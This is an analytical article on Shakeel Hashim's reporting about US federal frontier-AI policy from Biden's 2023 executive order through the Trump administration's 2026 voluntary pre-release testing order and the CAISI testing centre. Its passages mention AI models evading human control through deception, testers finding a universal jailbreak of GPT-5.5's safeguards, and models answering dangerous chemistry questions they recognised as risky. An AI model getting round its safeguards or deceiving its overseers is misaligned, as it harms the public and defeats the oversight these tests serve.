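# Shakeel Hashim on US Federal AI Policy under Biden and Trump

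## Hashim, Transformer and the Biden executive order

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist and the editor-in-chief of Transformer, an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his writing is about how the United States government should deal with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. President Joe Biden made the first broad attempt to do so in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the Biden order). President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Trump's administration has since published the AI Action Plan, a strategy released in July 2025, and in June 2026 it set up voluntary government access to some frontier models before release. Both administrations have also controlled which AI chips American companies may sell to China.

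Hashim has consistently held that AI companies may soon build systems dangerous enough to need government oversight. Opponents, several of them close to Trump, reply that early rules would hold American companies back while China catches up.

### Hashim and Transformer

Before founding Transformer, Hashim was a journalist and editor at The Economist, the technology site Protocol and the financial news company Finimize, and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Transformer's staff page. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good, and many of its members consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems.

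Hashim started Transformer alone in May 2024, a date given in the recruitment notice *We're hiring a policy reporter*, and for its first year it was mostly a weekly newsletter. He relaunched it in September 2025, announcing in Transformer a managing editor, a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area and a section for outside opinion. By April 2026 it had four people in its newsroom and over 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington, according to a second notice, *We're hiring a Head of Audience*. That is a small readership for a news outlet, but Transformer writes for "decision makers", and a few hundred of the right subscribers matter more to it than a large general audience.

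The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit whose leadership team includes Hashim, publishes Transformer. Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, all of which fund work on AI risk or campaign about it. In *AI Journalist*, a contributor's disclosure page, Bye writes that Open Philanthropy "funds lots of work on AI safety and advocacy". Transformer's main funder therefore also funds some of the people it covers.

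Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, reporters disclose the connection when they write about a funder, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. Transformer takes no advertising. These rules guard against donors pressuring editors, but they cannot do much about an editor, a donor and a readership who already agree that AI might be catastrophic. Transformer states openly that it covers AI on the premise that "societal-scale risks" are possible. That premise can bias which stories seem urgent and which side has to prove its case. A forecast of danger may be accepted more readily than an estimate of what compliance would cost. Hashim also mixes reporting with opinion, sometimes in one paragraph, so his factual claims are worth checking against the official documents.

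### What the Biden order required

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Each one has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cites the authority on which the president is acting, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. The main constraint is that authority, because a president can only direct how officials use powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. An order cannot create new law, or force a private company to do anything unless a statute allows it. The next president can revoke it by signing another order.

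Most of the Biden order stayed well within those limits, because it told agencies to study AI and write guidance. But its main safety provisions applied to private companies. For those, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) places the duty on companies that are developing, or intend to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at seriously dangerous tasks. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, running powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

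Nobody can tell whether a model fits that description before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but real training runs are well below the theoretical speed, so a few weeks is more realistic.

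A company over the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training process and the finished model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) from attack. It also had to report the results of its own red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and the steps it had taken in response. The order did not set a standard that models had to meet in these tests or give any official the power to stop a release.

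Commerce then tried to make this routine. In September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year, its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to another firm's *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*.

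### The weakness of a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and each improvement weakens a reporting threshold fixed at 10^26 operations. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given level of capability, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations now needs only 5 × 10^25, and its developer doesn't have to report it.

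That model could be just as dangerous as an older one that took twice as much computing, but the government would have received no test results for it. Officials would also have relied on each company's own count of its computing operations, with the reports on large clusters as a rough check.

The drafters did call the number interim and told Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. If Biden's order had survived to 2026, it might have had a lower threshold by then, or one based on tested abilities. Any rule that sets a computing threshold and never updates it has this weakness.

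### The case against the order

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI innovation" and imposes "radical left-wing ideas", as Euronews (2024) reported. Trump himself complained that Biden's approach was heavy-handed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*.

The complaint that the order was burdensome looks weak when applied to its core safety provisions. Quarterly paperwork is a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and nobody needed permission to build or sell anything. The complaint is stronger against what might have followed, because an agency that collects test results every quarter is well placed to start asking for better ones, and a company planning years ahead has to account for that. Much of the order also gave instructions on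 other subjects, including workplaces, education and public benefits, and the complaint about "left-wing ideas" makes more sense as an objection to those parts than to a request for cybersecurity data.

The legal objection is harder to dismiss. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that the president's authority under the Defense Production Act depends on how one reads "national defense". The statutory definition lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". A critic can fairly say that a company training a commercial chatbot is doing none of these, and that if a possible future misuse is enough to bring a product within the Act, hardly any technology falls outside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government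 needed to know how secure and reliable they were. That is a plausible reading of a loosely worded law. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide the question.

### Revocation and replacement

Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order and about 70 others. The law firm Mintz (2025) considered the move partly symbolic, because agencies had already delivered more than 60 studies and other documents. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025): "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded."

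That was true of the studies but not of the reporting duty, which recurred every quarter and so was never completed. At the time, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected finished documents to survive and other parts of the programme to be more vulnerable. Trump had also frozen pending regulations across the government, and the Commerce rule was still a draft. The reporting duty, the part of the Biden order that mattered most to people worried about dangerous models, therefore ended. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and a later president could use it to ask for the reports again.

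On 23 January Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Arnold & Porter's *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) describes three sets of actions under it. Three presidential advisers had to review everything done under the Biden order, so that agencies could suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. The budget office had to revise its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. The order created no reporting duty to replace the old one. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway explained to their law firm's clients in *AI* that the order did not automatically undo all earlier work.

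Hashim had anticipated most of this. The day after the November 2024 election, Hashim wrote in Transformer that repeal "could have big implications" and relayed reports that Trump's allies had a replacement ready, with "Manhattan Projects" for military AI and "industry-led" bodies to test models. Hashim was concerned partly because much of US AI governance, including the AI Safety Institute (a testing body in the Commerce Department), rested on the order. Readers objected that the order never mentions the institute, and Hashim published a correction two days later. Hashim added that the institute was carrying out standards and testing work that the order had assigned, so repeal would still hurt it.

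The issue of 24 January 2025, *Unravelling the Stargate spin*, led with a $500 billion plan for data centres. Hashim covered the revocation of Biden's order in a single sentence beginning "As expected" and called the new order a "placeholder". That term was accurate, since the new order mainly set a deadline for a plan.

### Vance in Paris

The administration's reasoning became clearer on 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings that had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety. Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). He also rebuked Europe (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

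*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest defence. It praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it, in favour of "permissionless innovation", under which companies build first and the law deals with harms as they appear. This approach has a good record with software, where most mistakes are reversible. Rob Miles, an AI researcher quoted in Wright and Echols's *AI Accelerationism Goes Global* (2025), called it depressing that the government had found the right approach to new technology and was applying it to practically the only one where it is a terrible idea. The central disagreement is whether the first serious harm from AI will be small enough to learn from.

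In *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, Hashim briefly dismissed Vance's speech as "jingoistic accelerationism" but directed most of the criticism at the hosts, for turning a safety meeting into a trade fair for French companies and for failing to bring the United States and China together. Hashim argued that countries left to themselves will each put national advantage first, so only binding international agreements can restrain them, and that "perhaps two years" remained to make such agreements. The two-year figure is the article's weakest point, because it relies on the early end of forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have products to sell. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that human-level AI could come within five years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said by 2027 but allowed for 2030.

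Transformer returned to these weeks in June 2026, in an article on Trump's later order on frontier models. *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* treats the revocation and the Paris speech as the start of a policy that was bound to collapse once models became dangerous enough. That judgement was made with hindsight, whereas Hashim's article of November 2024 considered Elon Musk's worries about AI, Vance's suspicion of regulation and Trump's own record, and ended by saying that "the only certainty is uncertainty".

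## The AI Action Plan and the Safety Institute renamed CAISI

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, signed by Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security. It does not bind any company. Its introduction describes AI as a race that the United States must win. The plan's first recommendations are that agencies find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, review investigations it opened under Biden in case they burden the industry.

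Hashim responded two days later in a Transformer column, *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. After months of what he called "reckless accelerationist rhetoric", he had expected a plan that would not acknowledge AI's risks even nominally, and he was surprised to find it "fine".

### What Hashim praised

Hashim started with research into interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (making it hard to trick). The plan does recommend this research, in more detail than his column gives. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and the next national research strategy would prioritise the subject. But the plan gives a different reason for the research than most AI safety researchers do. It says that unpredictable systems are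 hard to use in defence, so understanding them would allow the government to use them more. A military funder might care more about whether a model works under attack than about whether it would deceive its developer.

On evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), Hashim wrote that the plan kept CAISI's role in setting standards and assigned it to improve the science of testing. But the plan's text, reproduced in Georgetown University's AGORA collection as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives the scientific work to several agencies, led by CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A later section, which Hashim's column doesn't mention, gives CAISI the bigger job of leading tests of frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute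 for Law and AI whom Hashim quoted on other points, put that section first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

Hashim also undersold the biosecurity section. He said it required every institution with federal funds to have DNA screening. The plan would require institutions with federal research money to use DNA suppliers that check both the sequence ordered and the customer. This matters because someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model's help still has to obtain the physical DNA. The plan also calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. Of the measures Hashim praised, this came closest to a real obligation.

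The column's description of chip controls is accurate. The plan supports export controls, but it only tells agencies to "explore" using location features on AI chips to check that the chips are not in "countries of concern". Hashim noted that Senator Tom Cotton was already using that passage to promote a chip security bill.

### What he found missing

Hashim said clearly that the plan was inadequate. It avoids the subject of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute told Hashim that the plan missed a chance to discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Both points are largely correct, though the introduction does call for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". The research on control could also help with loss of control, even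 though the plan doesn't name that problem.

Hashim's most important criticism was that an "evaluations ecosystem" is only useful if companies evaluate their models, and nothing required them to. The plan's wording supports this criticism, since it has CAISI test models "in partnership with" their developers. The plan also doesn't specify any funding for interpretability research, and Hashim thought this section might be little more than lip service.

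Hashim reported that almost everyone he had spoken to was pleasantly surprised by the plan. But the four people he quoted all worked for organisations concerned with AI risk or AI regulation, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute, donates to Transformer's publisher. Their reactions show that the plan beat the low expectations of people worried about AI. Hashim also wrote that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI regulation, could support the plan, but he didn't quote Andreessen.

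Supporters of deregulation liked the plan for different reasons. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its more than 90 policy goals as a roadmap for innovation led by private companies. On that reading, the lack of a testing requirement is a strength. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose head Hashim had quoted, approved of the oversight measures but warned that withholding money from states with "onerous" AI laws could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

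More than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups rejected the whole approach. They published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that week, accusing the White House of letting technology and oil lobbyists write the rules. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Trump ally, complained that the White House plan ignored how much water data centres use.

### What the administration carried out

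The administration moved fastest on other parts of the plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises the three executive orders Trump signed on the day the plan was released. They sped up the approval of data centres, promoted exports of American AI and required agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. Trump presented the last order as an attack on "woke" AI, but Hashim thought it was milder than it sounded, though open to abuse. The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it brings together 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories and companies to use AI in science.

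The work on evaluations also went ahead. NIST lists a consortium with six groups working on measurement, an agreement to help the government test AI before buying it, and a CAISI evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. In July 2026 it added a platform that tests models on unseen data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). So the government got better at testing, as the plan recommended, but companies could still refuse testing. Hashim's doubt about research money is harder to settle because the plan set no figure to compare spending with.

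### State laws and the December 2025 order

The column also expressed relief that the plan did not propose a full moratorium on state AI laws. Seven weeks earlier, in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Hashim had reported that the Senate Commerce Committee was trying to pass a ten-year moratorium. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, the committee made compliance a condition of broadband grants. The Senate removed the measure on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

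Hashim was right that the Action Plan did not revive it. The plan says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. But the same section directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, as Hashim mentioned. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws get in the way of its work, which Hashim did not mention. Trump also called for a single federal system in his speech that day.

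On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which developed both ideas. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their broadband funding. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety.

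A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can preempt state law, and courts decide whether a state law conflicts with federal law. The December order therefore works mainly through pressure, because a state considering a new AI law now has to weigh the risk of being sued and losing a grant. Hashim described the Action Plan correctly but was too relieved about where the policy was going, even though his own June report had shown how determined the supporters of a moratorium were.

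Congress has been slower to act. In July 2026, reporter Veronica Irwin wrote in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that a draft federal AI bill had little chance of passing in that Congress because most Democrats thought its preemption clause was too broad.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the Biden order, and placed it inside NIST, an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It started with about $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for access to their new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then carried out their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute needed the companies' consent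 for this pre-release testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities before the public can use them.

Trump's return put the institute's survival in doubt. In February 2025 its first director left, and news reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which would have hit the institute especially hard because it was so new. The administration also left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit. The institute survived, and in late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that gave it largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omitted the word "safety".

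Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), of Harvard, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Hashim mentioned the change in the subtitles of his weekly issues of 30 May and 6 June, but led one with AI and unemployment and the other with the moratorium. In his July column he counted CAISI's continued role as one of the plan's good points, which is closer to MacKenzie's view.

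The new remit supports both readings. The old institute's stated concerns were national security, public safety and individual rights. The current remit is on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name the centre took when it was renamed again in autumn 2026. It limits security testing to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This leaves less room for work on loss of control, because much of the concern there is about models that do not exist yet. The centre must also study Chinese models and protect American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, starting with spreading the use of AI through the American economy.

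The renaming did not change the centre's powers. It has never had any authority over companies, so it cannot demand a model from them. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026.

### What CAISI tests

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations, which is a lot for a small office, but that number doesn't show whether any of them changed a company's decision.

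In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds data and evaluations for AI developers. The first result, DualChem, came out in October 2026. It is described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) and has 600 chemistry questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. The knowledge they test could be used for useful or harmful purposes. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

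Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The results suggest that a model's ability to spot a dangerous question doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse to answer. To make a weapon, a novice would need materials and laboratory skill as well as correct answers to chemistry questions.

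### Who decides whether a model is safe

Hashim returned to the lack of a duty to test in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. His Transformer column, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), relies mainly on tests by CAISI's British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

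Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model with similar abilities, from the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely and relied on safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The British testers needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the testers could not properly check the final version before release.

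Hashim argued that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-5.5 was safe, though he did not claim it was dangerous and accepted that the fix might work. Government testers could not verify the safeguards, and the company did not have to listen to them. He concluded that no developer should be the one to decide whether such a model is safe to release.

The case is good evidence for that argument because the testers themselves reported the gap in checking. Voluntary testing also did some good, since outsiders found a serious flaw and the company responded before launch. An opponent could say that testers just need a few more days of access, and that government permission is unnecessary. More access would deal with GPT-5.5, but not with a company that refuses to cooperate. The column doesn't say who should decide instead, or how safe a model would have to be.

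### CAISI on the sidelines

According to Irwin's July 2026 article, the Commerce Department's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that June came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have run tests days earlier, with little effect on the outcome. Hashim had objected to companies making the final decision, but here the government made it and its own technical experts still had little say.

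Irwin found the British institute much better placed than CAISI, with almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In safety reports on their latest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI could have passed on findings privately, so this is weaker evidence than the difference in budget. Like CAISI, the British institute cannot block a model's release, but it works closely with other parts of its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

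CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, apparently partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

In May the Commerce Department removed details of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation. Irwin reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban may have had exceptions, because NIST's site lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, but the public can no longer count on seeing what CAISI finds in American models. The centre has kept publishing guidance, including a draft on how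 to measure how much AI helps people attempting dangerous tasks.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the centre's second renaming followed an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The article puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Irwin's figure for the gap between the two budgets is smaller because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

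Congress could make the centre's position more secure. Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its remit by announcement because no statute sets out its duties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law. Irwin wrote that the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more authority. Companies could still refuse the centre's tests under the bill.

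## Government review of new models in 2026

### The request about Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the general public because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a group of trusted partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

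The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access, The Wall Street Journal reported. Officials apparently worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

Hashim wrote about the request in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a week after his column on GPT-5.5. He had argued in that column that companies should not decide alone how to release such models, so he did not object to the government stepping in, only to how it did so. The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and the government's only leverage was the threat of making a bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal,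 highly improvised licensing regime". Hashim blamed legislators, who had not acted in time despite years of warnings and many proposed frameworks.

He was right about the missing authority. By early June, for example, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and outsiders had no published rule from which to tell whether the White House had changed its mind. Written rules might not have prevented the improvisation, though. The government had an order on frontier models in place from 2 June, but the Commerce Department still blocked Mythos and another Anthropic model that month, a step the order does not provide for. A statute would bind officials more tightly than an order, but a president can pressure a company under either.

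### From the cancelled signing to the June 2026 order

For a few weeks that spring, the administration considered going much further. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other White House officials resisted, and the draft order that emerged made participation voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured it.

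Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called it off at the last minute. Fortune attributed the cancellation to a push by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's AI adviser. Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, and Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409 (the June 2026 order). The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model before others received it, which the final version reduced to 30.

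### How the order works

A developer can offer a new frontier model to the government for testing. Officials measure its hacking ability on a classified benchmark. If the model scores above a classified threshold, it can become a "covered frontier model", and the government may then have it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The order gives Wiles a specific role in deciding which models to designate. CSIS took that as a sign that political judgement would count for more than technical expertise.

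The window is meant to let agencies use the model to look for flaws in important software before attackers have one as good. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate these searches, confirm the flaws and distribute patches. But agencies can also use early access for attacks. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos in offensive operations.

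The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A commenter on Hashim's column about the order wrote that the May draft lacked this clause, and that the final text reads more like a guarantee against pre-release checks than a plan for them. The clause does not bind Congress, and a later president could revoke it along with the rest of the order.

| | Biden order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
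| Obligation | Companies had to report | Companies may take part |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Dangers considered | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
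| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The newer order is better in two respects. Officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account, and a threshold based on ability does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. But the Biden order applied even to companies that would have preferred not to disclose anything, while a company with worrying results can stay out of Trump's scheme. Officials also need access to a model to tell whether it exceeds the threshold, so the whole process depends on companies volunteering.

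Neither order did much about models that companies use internally before release. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst whom Transformer quoted, called 30 days a "reasonable compromise" but pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it.

### Was the order inevitable?

Hashim made his best-known argument about the order in *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, published in Transformer the day after the signing. He argued that models were always going to become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that any government would have to respond when they did. He said the fiercest opponents of regulation had avoided this conclusion by denying that models would ever become so capable, which they could no longer plausibly do after Mythos. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risk, was now urging Congress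 to "address catastrophic risk", and that the industry's main super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited money) had begun to endorse regulation.

Hashim cautioned that the framework was voluntary, covered only hacking, and did not specify what would happen if a model proved unacceptably dangerous. He also warned that Trump could change his mind. But he called the order a "watershed moment" and wrote that whether to regulate the most powerful models was "no longer a question".

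CSIS drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same text, taking it as proof that "accelerationists still rule the roost". It noted that the major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. It thought worry about Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach. But Ball agreed with Hashim about who had won. He considered the order a major victory for the officials concerned with safety and a significant loss for Sacks, and was "fairly confident this is a mistake" because he saw it as a step toward licensing.

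Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The order was a large change from Vance's speech in Paris but a small one from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing in May. Ball's position also shows a gap in Hashim's account of the other side. Ball's objections to licensing and classified rules did not depend on believing that models would stay harmless, so they still stand now that this belief has collapsed.

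It is harder to say what outcome would have counted against Hashim. If the thesis is only that a government will do something once a model is dangerous enough, almost nothing could refute it, since even a programme to patch federal computers would qualify. The June 2026 order does not confirm the stronger thesis that the government will regulate, in the ordinary sense of requiring companies to do things. For twelve days after the cancelled signing, an administration as sympathetic as opponents of regulation could hope for had seen Mythos and issued no order. If that had continued, Hashim could have said that the pressure was still building. A fair test would need a deadline and a minimum action, such as a binding duty on developers within a year of Mythos.

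The near miss also suggests that individuals mattered more than the word "inevitable" implies. With a different chief of staff, the May cancellation might have stood for months. Electoral pressure is another possible cause, because polls showed strong support for regulation and midterm elections were approaching. Hashim's explanation fits the details better, though, because the order dealt with the danger that Mythos had just made obvious, while an order written to please voters would probably have dealt with jobs or children.

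By September Hashim was describing the policy very differently. The heads of the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. In the opening column of Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026), Hashim wrote that Trump had "staked out a position of doing exactly nothing". That is an overstatement, because the June 2026 order was still in force, and it is hard to reconcile with a watershed three months earlier. Hashim predicted that voters would punish Trump for the position, citing a poll in which 60% wanted to slow AI down even if China got ahead, but acknowledged that AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters cared about.

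A model that is dangerous enough makes it hard for a government to do nothing, but the response can be weak, and the president can lose interest in it.

### The unpublished framework

The June 2026 order left the details to officials, who finished the review framework around the start of August. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about that. The same day, Senate Democrats complained that the administration's approach was unpredictable, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

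Hashim's response, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, relied on reporters' accounts of the framework. According to Axios, the framework applies to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. Hashim thought this defeated the purpose of replacing arbitrary decisions with predictable rules. A developer who cannot tell whether a model is covered has to ask the White House, much as Anthropic had to in the spring.

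He also objected that the framework exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These arguably pose the greatest risk, because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot withdraw them once others have copied them. A defender of the exemption could answer that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and that their makers would be unlikely to submit them to Washington anyway, though this doesn't apply to American models. The exemption may not have been settled, since the Daily Signal reported a day after the first accounts of it that officials were considering including open-weight models.

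Hashim's third objection was about models that companies use internally. The framework reportedly encourages companies to wait until a model is as close as possible to public release before sharing it. Once they share it, their employees can no longer use it. AI companies depend on their newest models for their own programming and research, so losing access to one would set them back. John Schulman, an AI researcher whom Hashim cited, pointed out that a company could give the government the finished version, with its full safety training, and let staff keep using an earlier, less safe one.

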